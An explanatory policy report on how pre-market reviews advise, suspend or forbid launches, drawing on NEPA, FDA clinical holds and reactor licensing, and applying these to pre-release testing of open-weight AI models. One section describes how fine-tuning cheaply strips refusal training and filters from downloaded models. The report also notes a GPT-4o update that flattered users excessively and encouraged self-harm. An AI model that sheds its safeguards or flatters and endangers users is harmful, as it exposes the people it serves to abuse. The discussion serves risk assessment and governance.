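# Advisory, suspensive and prohibitive pre-market review: precedents and their use for open-weight AI models

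## What does it mean for a review to advise, suspend or forbid?

Governments often require someone to examine a risky product or project before it starts. Before approving a dam, a US agency studies the damage the dam is likely to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads the plan for a drug trial before any patient takes the drug, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a finished reactor may run. In each case the reviewer may conclude that the risk is too high, or that nobody has shown it to be low enough. Either conclusion is an *adverse finding*. What happens next depends less on how alarming the finding is than on whether the law treats it as advice, as a reason to pause, or as a bar. Governments that want to test artificial intelligence (AI) models before release face the same choice. It is hardest for models that developers plan to let anyone download, because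 nobody can recall them after release.

### Three legal effects

An adverse finding has *advisory effect* when someone must make it or consider it, but the launch may lawfully go ahead anyway. The best-known American example is the environmental impact statement (EIS), a study that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires before a federal agency takes a major action with significant effects on the environment. Under the amended text that the NRC reproduces, the statement must cover the reasonably foreseeable adverse effects. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* reports that the courts decided NEPA is a procedural law, which requires agencies to consider the impacts and inform the public. If an EIS predicts that a highway will destroy a wetland, NEPA does not stop the highway as long as the agency has studied the loss properly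 and published the study, though some other law might.

A finding has *suspensive effect* when it stops the activity until someone resolves a stated problem or a period runs out. Federal regulations (eCFR) define a clinical hold as an FDA order that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one under way. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* (an IND, or investigational new drug application, is the filing made to start human trials) gives the example of a plan to dose every volunteer at the same time with a product that could well cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. The FDA can hold the trial on that ground. The sponsor, the company or institution behind the trial, can then rewrite the plan so that volunteers take the drug one after another, and may begin once the FDA tells it that the hold is over.

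*Prohibitive effect* means that a launch is unlawful unless the reviewer has approved it. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an effective approval. An adverse finding therefore leaves the drug's legal position unchanged, because selling it was already unlawful before the review. A reactor's operating licence works the same way.

A review that suspends differs from one that forbids in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. A clinical trial may begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application unless the FDA puts it on hold, while a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. The two kinds of review can still look similar to an applicant, because a company can run out of money before a hold is lifted, and a company whose drug is turned down may fix the application and try again.

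A criticism's legal effect depends on the instrument the agency chooses, not on its content. The FDA may write to a sponsor at any time about weaknesses in a trial. Unless a hold order accompanies the letter, such comments are "solely advisory" under the eCFR, and the sponsor need not change the trial or even reply. With a hold order, the same concern can stop the trial.

### The other choices that decide how hard a review bites

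Much of a review's force comes from its smaller rules, most importantly the one that sets who must prove what. Drug approval puts the burden on the applicant. The eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* (a new drug application, the request to sell) lets the FDA refuse, among other grounds, if tests show the drug to be unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. For reactors, the eCFR's *Issuance of operating license* makes the licence depend on a finding of "reasonable assurance" that operation will not endanger the public, and a companion rule on the NRC's site requires the applicant's proposals to supply that assurance.

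To impose a clinical hold, the FDA must find at least one of a list of faults, such as an unreasonable and significant risk of injury to trial participants. This puts the burden mostly on the reviewer, but the list also includes an application with too little information to assess the risks, so a sponsor gains nothing by leaving information out. An environmental impact statement (EIS), by contrast, requires no one to prove safety. The agency must describe the project's effects, and under the U.S. Code it is responsible for the statement's contents even if the project's sponsor wrote the draft.

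Deadlines also matter, as does the *default on silence*, which is what the law allows when the reviewer has not decided in time. A trial sponsor who hears nothing from the FDA for thirty days may start. Once the FDA has imposed a hold, it has thirty days to answer the sponsor's full reply, but the sponsor must keep waiting if the answer is late. Under the same set of rules, the default therefore depends on whether the FDA has already found a problem with the trial. For new drugs, the regulations, as CustomsMobile reprints them, give the FDA 180 days for a first review, which the agency and the applicant may agree to adjust. If the FDA misses that deadline, the application is not automatically approved.

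An agency has two years to finish an environmental impact statement and may extend that time in consultation with the applicant. If it misses the deadline, the sponsor can go to court, and the judge sets a new one, normally within 90 days of the order. The order requires the agency to finish the statement but does not give the sponsor permission to build. The reactor rule on operating licences sets no deadline.

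A reviewer who can stop something usually has to give reasons, although the timing varies. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone with a brief explanation and has up to thirty days to send a written one. When it declines to approve a drug in its present form, it sends a complete response letter describing the specific deficiencies, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012). Giving reasons makes a *cure* possible, meaning that the applicant can answer the finding and have it lifted. For example, a company can repeat an animal study that fell short if it knows which one it was, but not if it knows only that officials are uneasy.

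The remaining two choices are where an applicant can appeal and who may override the reviewer. A trial sponsor can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold. A drug applicant can ask for a formal hearing, or take a scientific dispute up through the Division Director and the Office Director to the Center Director. With an EIS there is no one to override, because the agency that receives the unfavorable findings also makes the decision. In the other three systems, the applicant cannot override the reviewer on its own authority.

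The table sets these choices side by side, in simplified form.

| Review and effect | Who must prove what | Deadline | If the reviewer is silent | Grounds | Cure | Appeal | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIS (advisory) | Agency describes effects | Two years, extendable | Court sets new date | Foreseeable significant effects | None needed | Lawsuit | Deciding agency |
| Clinical hold (suspensive) | FDA finds listed fault | 30 days | Trial may start | Listed risks and gaps | Full written reply | Reconsideration | Senior FDA officials |
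| Drug approval (prohibitive) | Applicant shows safety and effectiveness | 180 days, adjustable | No sale | Listed reasons for refusal | Correct and resubmit | FDA hearing | Center Director |
| Reactor licence (prohibitive) | Applicant supports "reasonable assurance" | None in licence rule | No operation | Missing required finding | Amended application | Hearing | The Commission |

### Open-weight and hosted models

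The AI models discussed here are large files of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model generates outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as *open-weight* when its weights are freely available for download. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it, or train it further into a *derivative model*. The common label "open source" is usually wrong for these models because most developers keep back the training data and the code that produced the weights, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

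With a *hosted model*, the file stays on the developer's servers. Users send and receive text, and the developer decides who has access and under what limits. Some arrangements fall in between, such as downloads for approved users only. Hosting can give the developer very fine control over access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model customer by customer over security concerns. Such a request would make no sense for a file on a public website, because anyone could download it.

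### What a pre-release evaluation tests

A pre-release evaluation tests a finished model before the public gets it. One part measures dangerous capability, meaning whether the model could give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Another measures the strength of safeguards such as the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. For a hosted model, these two parts cover much of what a reviewer needs to know, because the developer can add filters and watch for abuse.

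Filters and refusal training do not go far enough for an open-weight model, because its users can change it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone with the weights can trivially switch off external filters. Refusal training is only a little harder to remove, because an attacker can do it by fine-tuning the model, meaning training it further on a modest number of chosen examples. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that they withstand thousands of examples of such training, but when other researchers attacked them, the best held out for only several hundred steps. Even a safeguard that withstood thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes of work and tens of dollars to defeat.

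The evaluation of an open-weight model therefore also needs to test how the model behaves after modification. Testers fine-tune the model for harm, edit or delete some of its weights, or merge it with another model, as an attacker might, and then measure what it can do. Tse and colleagues consider ordinary question-and-answer testing only a lower bound on the worst case, and they consider worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before open release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

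That case also shows that a test result can leave much unsettled. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that when OpenAI assessed its larger gpt-oss model in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Taken alone, the score is a warning, because the public was about to receive nearly the best capability OpenAI had in that area. But other open-weight models already available for download did about as well, so by that comparison the release added little. A reviewer has to decide whether the finding is the capability itself or the *marginal risk*, the increase over what people can already get.

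### Why publication is close to irreversible

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours because every user reaches it through the same servers. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could take down its own copy of that model, but not the copies other people had downloaded.

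The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it. The developer also cannot see who uses the model or for what, and so may never learn that a recall would be a good idea. If the model has a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who want the flaw will keep the old version.

Releasing a model's weights is "close to" irreversible rather than fully so, because a model is harder to find once the main sites stop offering it, and the largest models need computing power and expertise that few people have. Tse and colleagues accept that these requirements concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors, but they also note that one capable team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for people without those skills to download. Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo harm already done either, but unlike withdrawing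 open weights, it stops further use of the model.

The older systems of review mostly assume that some control over the product remains after launch. If the FDA terminates an investigational drug application, the sponsor must end the trials and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused supplies. The NRC can license a new reactor to test at no more than 1 percent of full power before it allows more. The reviewer therefore has another chance to correct a mistake made in the first review. Once a model's weights are published, there is almost no such chance, which is why some developers now release in stages. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through hosted access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete.

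The order of events matters because waiting too long is easier to correct than publishing too soon. As Tse and colleagues put it, a closed model can become open later, but an open one cannot become closed. This is a serious argument for giving an adverse finding more than advisory effect, but it does not settle the matter because waiting has drawbacks too: researchers lose a model they could have studied, defenders lose a tool, and a rival may publish something similar in the meantime.

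A suspension also assumes that the applicant can fix the problem, as the drug sponsor does by staggering its doses. If a review finds that users can strip out a model's safeguards, the developer may have no fix to offer. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. A suspension on that ground could last indefinitely and amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. So the question is which legal effect a finding made just before an irreversible release should have, and what burden of proof, deadline and provision for fixing the problem should come with it.

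## What happens when an environmental impact statement predicts serious harm?

An environmental impact statement is only advisory, so an agency may approve a project even when its own study predicts serious harm. NEPA does not let courts overturn an approval on the ground that the project is harmful, but they can overturn it if the study of the harm was missing or inadequate. Opponents have used such court challenges to delay railways and crops for years.

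### From trigger to decision

NEPA covers what federal agencies build, pay for or permit, from highways to reactor licences. The current text, U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), covers an action only if the agency has substantial control over it and responsibility for it. It excludes private projects with little or no federal money or involvement, so it does not apply when a company can launch a product without a federal permit or grant.

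For an action that does count, the agency first decides how much study the action needs. If it has already listed the activity as one that normally does no significant harm (a "categorical exclusion"), it usually writes no study. If it expects no significant effect, or cannot tell, it writes an environmental assessment of at most 75 pages. It must write a full statement only if a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable.

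More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) estimates that about 99 percent of reviews end with a categorical exclusion or an environmental assessment rather than a full impact statement. The agency's initial judgment about harm therefore matters a great deal, because an agency that wrongly expects no serious harm never writes the statement that might have corrected its mistake.

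When an agency begins a full statement, it publishes a notice of intent requesting public comment on alternatives and impacts, and it consults other agencies with relevant expertise. The statement must cover the project's foreseeable effects, the harms that would be unavoidable if it went ahead, and a reasonable range of alternatives. One of those alternatives is doing nothing, and the agency must count any environmental damage that inaction would cause. The statement must also list any irreversible commitments of federal resources.

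For more than four decades, the agency's standard next steps were to publish a draft, take public comments on it, typically for at least 45 days, and issue a final statement. It then waited at least 30 days before signing a *record of decision*, the document in which it announces its choice and reasons. The comment period and the 30-day wait came from regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that NEPA created, not from the Act itself. The Council withdrew those regulations by an interim rule in February 2025 and made the withdrawal final on January 8, 2026, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

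Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Congressional Research Service reports that only some still invite comment on a draft. The statute guarantees one round of public comment, which comes with the notice of intent, before a draft exists.

Congress has tried to make statements shorter and faster to prepare. Amendments passed in 2023 set the two-year deadline and limit a statement to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity. Citations and appendices do not count toward either limit, so an agency can keep detail by moving it to an appendix. Since July 2025 a sponsor can also pay for a faster review. The fee is 125 percent of the expected cost of preparing the statement, or of supervising the work if the sponsor writes it, and the agency must then finish within a year of the notice of intent.

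### Approving a project that the study calls harmful

In the leading case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection that the Forest Service needed a worked-out plan for reducing environmental damage before it could permit a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. As LexPlug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* summarises the ruling, an environmental impact statement must discuss possible mitigation measures in reasonable detail, but the agency may act without adopting a complete plan. In the Court's words, NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Court said the Forest Service could lawfully have permitted the resort even if doing so would have destroyed the entire local mule deer herd.

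The challengers also wanted a worst-case analysis. The Council's regulations had once required one, but the Council had replaced that requirement with a more flexible standard based on credible scientific evidence, and the Court deferred to the change. The worst-case testing that Tse and colleagues want before any open release of an AI model therefore has a precedent in environmental review, although regulators later dropped the requirement.

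Thirty-six years later the Court considered NEPA again, in a dispute over an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, wrote a statement of more than 3,600 pages. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Board concluded that the line's transport and economic benefits outweighed the harm identified in the statement. It approved the line in December 2021. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval because it thought the Board had not looked hard enough at the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

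The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8-0 in May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, reprinted by the law firm Rieders Travis in *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock." Under the decision, courts must defer substantially to the agency on what a statement covers and in how much detail. The agency also need not study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review, so the Board could leave out the drilling and the refining. A similar limit on AI reviews could exclude much of what evaluators test for, since the harm usually comes from what other people later do with a model.

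### How a duty to study turns into delay

NEPA gives opponents no general right to sue, so they sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies, and argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. The judge reviews the agency's record to decide whether it studied the harm reasonably. The severity of the predicted harm does not decide the case, so a thorough statement that predicts a disaster is fairly safe in court, and safer than one that predicts little harm but has a gap in its analysis.

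If the challenger wins, the judge can choose among several remedies. A *remand* sends the matter back to the agency to fix. *Vacatur* cancels the study or the approval that depended on it, and a project that needs the approval must then wait for a new one. An *injunction* orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, vacatur is the ordinary remedy and injunctions are less common.

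Judges sometimes depart from the ordinary remedy, vacatur, usually after weighing how serious the agency's error was against the disruption that vacating the approval would cause. In one case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., left an approval in place because the agency would probably fix its study and vacatur would have endangered the project's financing. In another, a western appeals court let federal leases stand but banned disturbing the ground until the agency had complied.

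*Seven County* makes vacatur harder to get. Even if a statement falls short, a court should not necessarily cancel the approval unless it has reason to believe that a fuller study might lead the agency to reject the project. Awkwardly, this gives more protection to an agency that was clearly set on approval than to one that a fuller study might have swayed.

A challenger can ask for a preliminary injunction to halt the project until the court rules. It must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that both the balance of hardships and the public interest favor a halt. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine repeated a practical reason for acting early: a bad decision becomes harder to undo as time passes and suppliers, workers and local officials adjust to it.

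Lawsuits are common for large projects. Among 355 major transport and energy projects that completed a federal environmental study between 2010 and 2018, 28 percent of those that needed a full statement faced a lawsuit before development. Of the projects in litigation, 89 percent faced a claim that the agency had violated NEPA. Solar projects had the highest litigation rate, at nearly two-thirds, compared with 50 percent for pipelines, 38 percent for wind farms and 31 percent for transmission lines. NEPA is meant to protect the environment, but it heavily burdens some projects that would reduce pollution.

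The Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger, as the Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* points out. That record does little to protect developers, because the lower courts have been more willing to side with challengers and an appeal takes years. When the Board won the Uinta case, three and a half years after the railway was approved, construction had not begun.

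### A crop that spreads by itself

Genetically engineered alfalfa is the closest environmental precedent for a published AI model, because both can spread beyond their owners' control. Monsanto's Roundup Ready alfalfa survives the company's weedkiller. Bees carry alfalfa pollen from field to field, and growers of conventional alfalfa feared the new gene would end up in their crops. Monsanto could not sell the seed freely until the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, released it from regulation.

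APHIS wrote only the shorter environmental assessment. More than 500 comments opposed the release, mainly over contamination, according to a case history from Ohio State University. The agency found no significant impact and approved the release. In February 2007 a federal court in California ruled that APHIS should have prepared a full statement. The court cancelled the release and then banned almost all new planting until the agency finished the statement. Monsanto (2007) told farmers that they could still grow, harvest and sell alfalfa planted by March 30 of that year, so the ban slowed the crop's spread but did not reverse it. A court could do no more about an AI model that people had already downloaded, and probably less, because copies of a file are much harder to find than fields.

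In June 2010 the Supreme Court lifted the ban in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*. It objected to the breadth of the order, which stopped APHIS from allowing even a small, isolated release before the full statement was ready. Biofortified's *Supreme Court Decides on Alfalfa Case* (2010) quotes the Court's reasoning that if the agency limited a release tightly enough, the risk of gene flow "could be virtually nonexistent." The Court also said that a court should not add an injunction where vacatur is enough to protect the challengers.

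In a dissent quoted in *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), Justice Stevens wrote that APHIS had little ability to monitor or enforce planting limits, and that contamination could ruin farmers' livelihoods and the alfalfa market for years. The disagreement was largely about enforcement. A partial release is a sensible compromise if the product stays within the limits set for it. The majority thought APHIS might be able to design conditions that would contain the crop, but Stevens doubted that anyone would make farmers follow them. The same doubt applies to releasing model weights only to approved users, because one of them may pass the file on.

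Monsanto's victory changed little at first. Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto Case* (2010) explained on the day of the ruling that the release was still cancelled, so farmers could plant virtually none of the crop. APHIS then completed its statement and released the alfalfa without planting restrictions early in 2011. New planting had stopped for nearly four years, although no court had ruled that the crop was too dangerous to sell. When planting stopped, the only official finding on the matter was favorable, but the agency had reached it without enough study.

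After a court also cancelled the release of engineered sugar beets, APHIS prepared a partial release, under conditions meant to last until it had finished the full environmental impact statement. It published the statement in June 2012 and deregulated the crop the next month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deregulating Genetically Engineered Alfalfa and Sugar Beets*. Some members of the House of Representatives wanted to go further and require the Secretary of Agriculture to let growers continue planting, under conditions, whenever a court cancelled a release. This would have made continued planting the default after a successful lawsuit, rather than a halt, but the proposal did not pass in that Congress.

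### Time, paper and better decisions

The best figures on timing come from the Council on Environmental Quality, which measured the time from notice of intent to final version for 1,903 statements finished between 2010 and 2024. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, and the share finished within two years rose from 24 to 41 percent. Much of the improvement came before Congress set the two-year deadline in June 2023, so the deadline cannot be the main explanation. Fifteen statements took between 13 and 14 years.

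These are calendar times, so they include months when nobody was working on the statement, perhaps because the applicant had changed its plans. The Council did not try to separate the causes of delay. It also left out statements that agencies had withdrawn or cancelled. Some of those may have been for projects that a forecast of serious harm helped to stop, which defenders of NEPA would count among its successes.

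Critics say that NEPA produces mostly paperwork and delay. The Cato Institute says some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a weapon against major infrastructure. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court said that agencies that fear litigation take more time and write longer statements, even when no one sues. The statement for the railway in that case ran to 637 pages, with some 3,000 more in appendices, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

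Shorter statements may not reduce delay, however. The R Street Institute (2021) reports that the median statement shrank from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019, and warns that shorter statements could be worse. Agencies that spent longer on their NEPA documents tended to win more often in court. Those with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service may attract suits because of the land it manages. If haste is part of the cause, a strict deadline will move some of the delay from the agency to the courts. The deference to agencies that *Seven County* requires should reduce delay in court.

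NEPA's defenders reply that critics blame it for delays with other causes. The Center for Progressive Reform finds that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay between a project's proposal and its completion, and that by some estimates up to 98 percent of decisions are made without a full impact statement. This is a good response to the claim that NEPA slows government in general, but it is less convincing for large, contested projects, which make up a small share of reviews and are the ones that opponents take to court.

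Disclosure can improve decisions. In the early 1970s the Army Corps of Engineers was planning a 19,700-acre reservoir at Wallisville, Texas. After a 1974 appeals ruling on its environmental statement, the Corps cut the reservoir to 5,600 acres, according to a later account by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The ruling had called only for a supplement to the old statement, but the Corps wrote a new one for the smaller reservoir. Wallisville is a single case, and nobody can observe what the Corps would have built if no one had sued. The same problem makes NEPA's benefits hard to estimate in general, whereas delay can be measured from dates. Critics therefore have better numbers than defenders do, but that doesn't by itself make them right.

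The case for disclosure is weakest when officials have committed to a project before the study begins. They can then write the statement to withstand a lawsuit, and after *Seven County* they have less reason to fear losing one.

### Who writes the study, and who checks it

In each of these cases, the agency that decided on the project was also responsible for the study. An environmental impact statement is closer to an AI developer's report on its own model than to an independent evaluation.

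The nearer equivalent of an outside evaluator is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under section 309 of the Clean Air Act, it reviews and publicly comments on other agencies' impact statements for projects that it neither proposed nor has to approve. If it finds a project environmentally unsatisfactory, it must refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, which cannot stop the project either. In its 2026 rule, the Council says the referral provision merely reinforces its advisory role. An EPA objection therefore leads to more advice, whereas wildlife agencies' opinions on endangered species are binding in practice.

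The former regulations also set out how agencies should refer such disputes before a decision, according to *National Environmental Policy Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. The Council withdrew that procedure with the rest of the regulations, but the statute still requires the EPA to make referrals.

Outside comments can still matter because they become part of the public record. The lead agency must obtain the views of federal agencies with relevant expertise and make them available to the President, the Council and the public. If the lead agency ignores a specific objection, a challenger can cite that objection in court.

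How much comments on a draft statement help depends on who makes them. *Sierra Club Nyc v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* concerned a plan to build a New York highway on landfill in the river. The National Marine Fisheries Service, a specialist reviewer, said the draft statement contained too little information for a valid assessment of the probable environmental impacts, particularly on marine life. Comments from the EPA, a generalist reviewer, touched only tangentially on the marine effects.

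## How does a clinical hold stop a drug trial, and how is it lifted?

A clinical hold from the FDA can stop a drug trial the same day, whereas an objection from the Environmental Protection Agency leads to more advice. Most sponsors eventually get the hold lifted, though it often takes months and some give up.

### From filing to first dose

An investigational new drug application (IND) exempts a sponsor from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs. Under the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the exemption covers research only. The sponsor may not sell the drug commercially and needs the FDA's written permission to charge trial participants for it.

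The application contains a general research plan, a protocol (the detailed instructions) for each study, and supporting evidence such as animal test results. The trial may begin after thirty days if the FDA has not responded, or sooner if the agency clears it.

The FDA's silence normally allows a trial to proceed, but not when emergency research enrolls patients who cannot give informed consent. The sponsor of such a trial must wait for the FDA's written authorization, even if the agency misses its thirty-day deadline. The people whom a published AI model might harm have not agreed to the risk either, so this exception may be a better precedent for AI than the ordinary rule.

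Human testing usually proceeds in three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1 mainly measures side effects and how the body handles the drug, typically in 20 to 80 closely monitored people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people. In phase 1, the FDA's review concentrates on participants' safety. In the later phases, the FDA also considers whether the trial is likely to produce useful evidence.

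### What a hold stops, and on what grounds

The Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) explains that a full hold stops every trial under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some of them or one part of a protocol. If the trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is under way, no new participants may start treatment, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), the FDA sometimes allows this if the potential benefits outweigh the risks of further treatment.

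Besides unreasonable risk and missing information, the FDA can hold a phase 1 trial because the doctors running it are unqualified, or because their brochure on the drug is misleading or materially incomplete. A fifth ground protects access to trials for life-threatening diseases. In these trials, the sponsor generally may not exclude men or women who could have children merely because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

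The FDA considers information missing when, for example, animal studies do not support the proposed dose or the sponsor has described impurities too poorly for anyone to judge the hazard.

The FDA can also put a phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its design is clearly unable to meet its objectives, because such a trial would expose participants to risk without producing useful results.

The FDA has more grounds for holding a study that is not "adequate and well-controlled", meaning one that could not supply proper evidence of whether the drug works. It may hold such a study if the study draws participants away from a better one, if another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk, or if the Commissioner decides the study would not be in the public interest. This last ground is nearly open-ended but applies only to these weaker studies.

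### How a sponsor gets the trial back

Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must first try to resolve the problem through discussion with the sponsor. If that fails, the director of the review division issues the hold and then provides a written explanation.

The sponsor then prepares a *complete response*, which must address every issue in the order. A reply that leaves one out does not start the FDA's thirty-day deadline to answer. Congress created that deadline in the Modernization Act, and the FDA changed its regulations to match. The agency's answer must either lift the hold or maintain it, and give reasons.

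If every trial under an IND has been on hold for a year, the FDA may place the application on inactive status after giving the sponsor thirty days to object. The sponsor must then return or dispose of its stocks of the drug, but it can revive the application by submitting a new plan and protocols, which the FDA again has thirty days to review.

After five years of inactivity, the FDA may propose to terminate the application. The sponsor can respond in writing and, if the FDA rejects the response, ask for a hearing. In an emergency, the FDA can terminate first and offer the hearing afterwards. These steps reduce the risk that a suspension will become a ban without a formal decision, because the FDA must normally notify and hear the sponsor before terminating the application. Some risk remains because the FDA has no duty to begin this process and may leave the hold in place.

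### How often the FDA imposes holds, and how they end

The clearest count of clinical holds comes from fiscal year 2013, when the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first thirty days. The most common reasons were manufacturing and product quality, followed by problems with the trial itself and then with the animal studies. Applications from companies and academic researchers were put on hold at about the same rate. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. The count excludes holds on trials already under way, as well as gene and cell therapies, which go to the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER).

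The FDA puts cancer drugs on hold at a similar rate. Awesome Capital (2024) reports an FDA analysis of 956 cancer products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017. The agency put 75 of them on hold, or about 8 percent. It imposed two-thirds of these holds before phase 1 began, usually over safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising the dose, or who could enroll.

Holds have become more common, partly because there are more trials. The same account cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in which holds rose 66 percent between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose 43 percent. The Pink Sheet obtained counts showing that CDER's holds rose from 234 in 2018 to 380 in fiscal year 2022 (121 of them partial), while CBER's holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 to 70 over about the same period. The *Journal*'s total for 2022 is 747, far more than the Pink Sheet's figures for the two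 centers together, so the two publications must have counted holds differently.

Evidence on how long holds last comes mainly from cases that companies have made public. Between January 2020 and December 2022, companies announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies. The FDA lifted about 80 percent of them, after 6.2 months on average. That average excludes holds still in force, so it probably understates the usual wait. The most common trigger was a patient's injury or death, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the protocol.

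A larger list, by Venkatesh and Pacifici, covers 94 holds on all kinds of drugs between January 2020 and January 2024. CGTLive (2024) reports that 48 concerned clinical data, 27 manufacturing and 19 preclinical work. Cancer trials accounted for 43 percent of the holds but only 22 percent of all trials.

The FDA imposes hundreds of holds a year, and public lists contain only a small share of them. A publicly traded company whose late-stage trial has injured someone will usually have to tell its investors about the hold, whereas a startup with an impurity problem may not disclose its hold at all. This probably explains why manufacturing problems are the most common reason for holds in the full count for 2013, while injuries are the most common reason in the public cases.

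Some drug programs do not resume after a clinical hold. BioWorld reports that Biomea resumed its diabetes studies in September 2024 after the FDA lifted a hold, but Rapt Therapeutics shut down its asthma and eczema program that November after a hold.

### A gene-editing trial, from order to release

Gene editing is a hard case for clinical holds because doctors can't reverse a dose. Nex-z, a treatment from the American company Intellia Therapeutics, uses a single infusion to switch off a gene in the liver. The gene makes a protein that builds up in the heart or nerves of people with transthyretin amyloidosis. In 2025 Intellia was running two phase 3 trials: MAGNITUDE, for patients with heart disease, and the much smaller MAGNITUDE-2, for patients with nerve damage.

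A patient in Intellia Therapeutics' MAGNITUDE trial received the drug nex-z on September 30, 2025. On October 24 the company learned that the patient had signs of severe liver injury, which met the protocol's conditions for pausing the trial. On October 27 it announced that it had stopped dosing and screening in both MAGNITUDE and a second trial, MAGNITUDE-2 (Intellia Therapeutics, 2025). By then more than 650 people had enrolled in MAGNITUDE and 47 in MAGNITUDE-2, and over 450 of them had probably received the drug.

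The FDA put both trials on hold on October 29. The company had already paused dosing, so the main effect of the hold was that the company could no longer resume without the FDA's agreement.

The patient died on November 5. The treating physician said other illnesses complicated the case. On November 6, eight days after the order, Intellia Therapeutics was still waiting for the FDA's written explanation, but it had already told trial sites to test patients' blood more often in the weeks after dosing. Its shares fell almost 29 percent on news of the death, according to pharmaphorum's *Intellia shares fall after hospitalised CRISPR patient dies*.

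The FDA lifted the two holds separately. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) announced on January 27, 2026, that the hold on MAGNITUDE-2 had ended, 90 days after the order. No patient in that trial had suffered liver injury of the same severity. The hold on MAGNITUDE lasted until March 2, or 124 days. For both trials, the company agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely, provide guidance on short-term steroid treatment, and exclude patients with certain liver abnormalities. Intellia Therapeutics reported that MAGNITUDE also had to exclude people with very weak hearts or recent cardiovascular instability.

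The hold protected people who had not yet received nex-z. MAGNITUDE aims to enroll about 1,200 patients, so several hundred were still to come, and the FDA could set new terms for all of them. The hold could do little for the 450 or so people who had already received the drug, apart from prompting doctors to watch them more closely.

### Why thirty days of silence is a tolerable default

A drug trial can begin without a response from the FDA. If the agency overlooks a danger in a new application, the initial harm is usually limited because the drug first reaches a few dozen people under close observation. The sponsor must promptly report serious and unexpected reactions, and the FDA can impose a hold at any later point. The sponsor also has good reason to cooperate, because it will eventually need the FDA's approval to sell the drug.

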